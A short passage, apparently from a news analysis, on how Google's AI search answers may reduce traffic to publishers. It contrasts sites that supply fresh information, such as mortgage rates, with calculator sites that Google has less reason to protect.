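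Stein told Eadicicco that there is still a need for good websites made and maintained by people. That is surely true where Search depends on new information. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that publishers with fewer visitors may produce less, eventually leaving AI answers with poorer material. Google has a reason to prevent this, since a mortgage page needs someone to publish this week's rates, but it has much less reason to protect the calculator sites, whose formulas will still work after the sites close.
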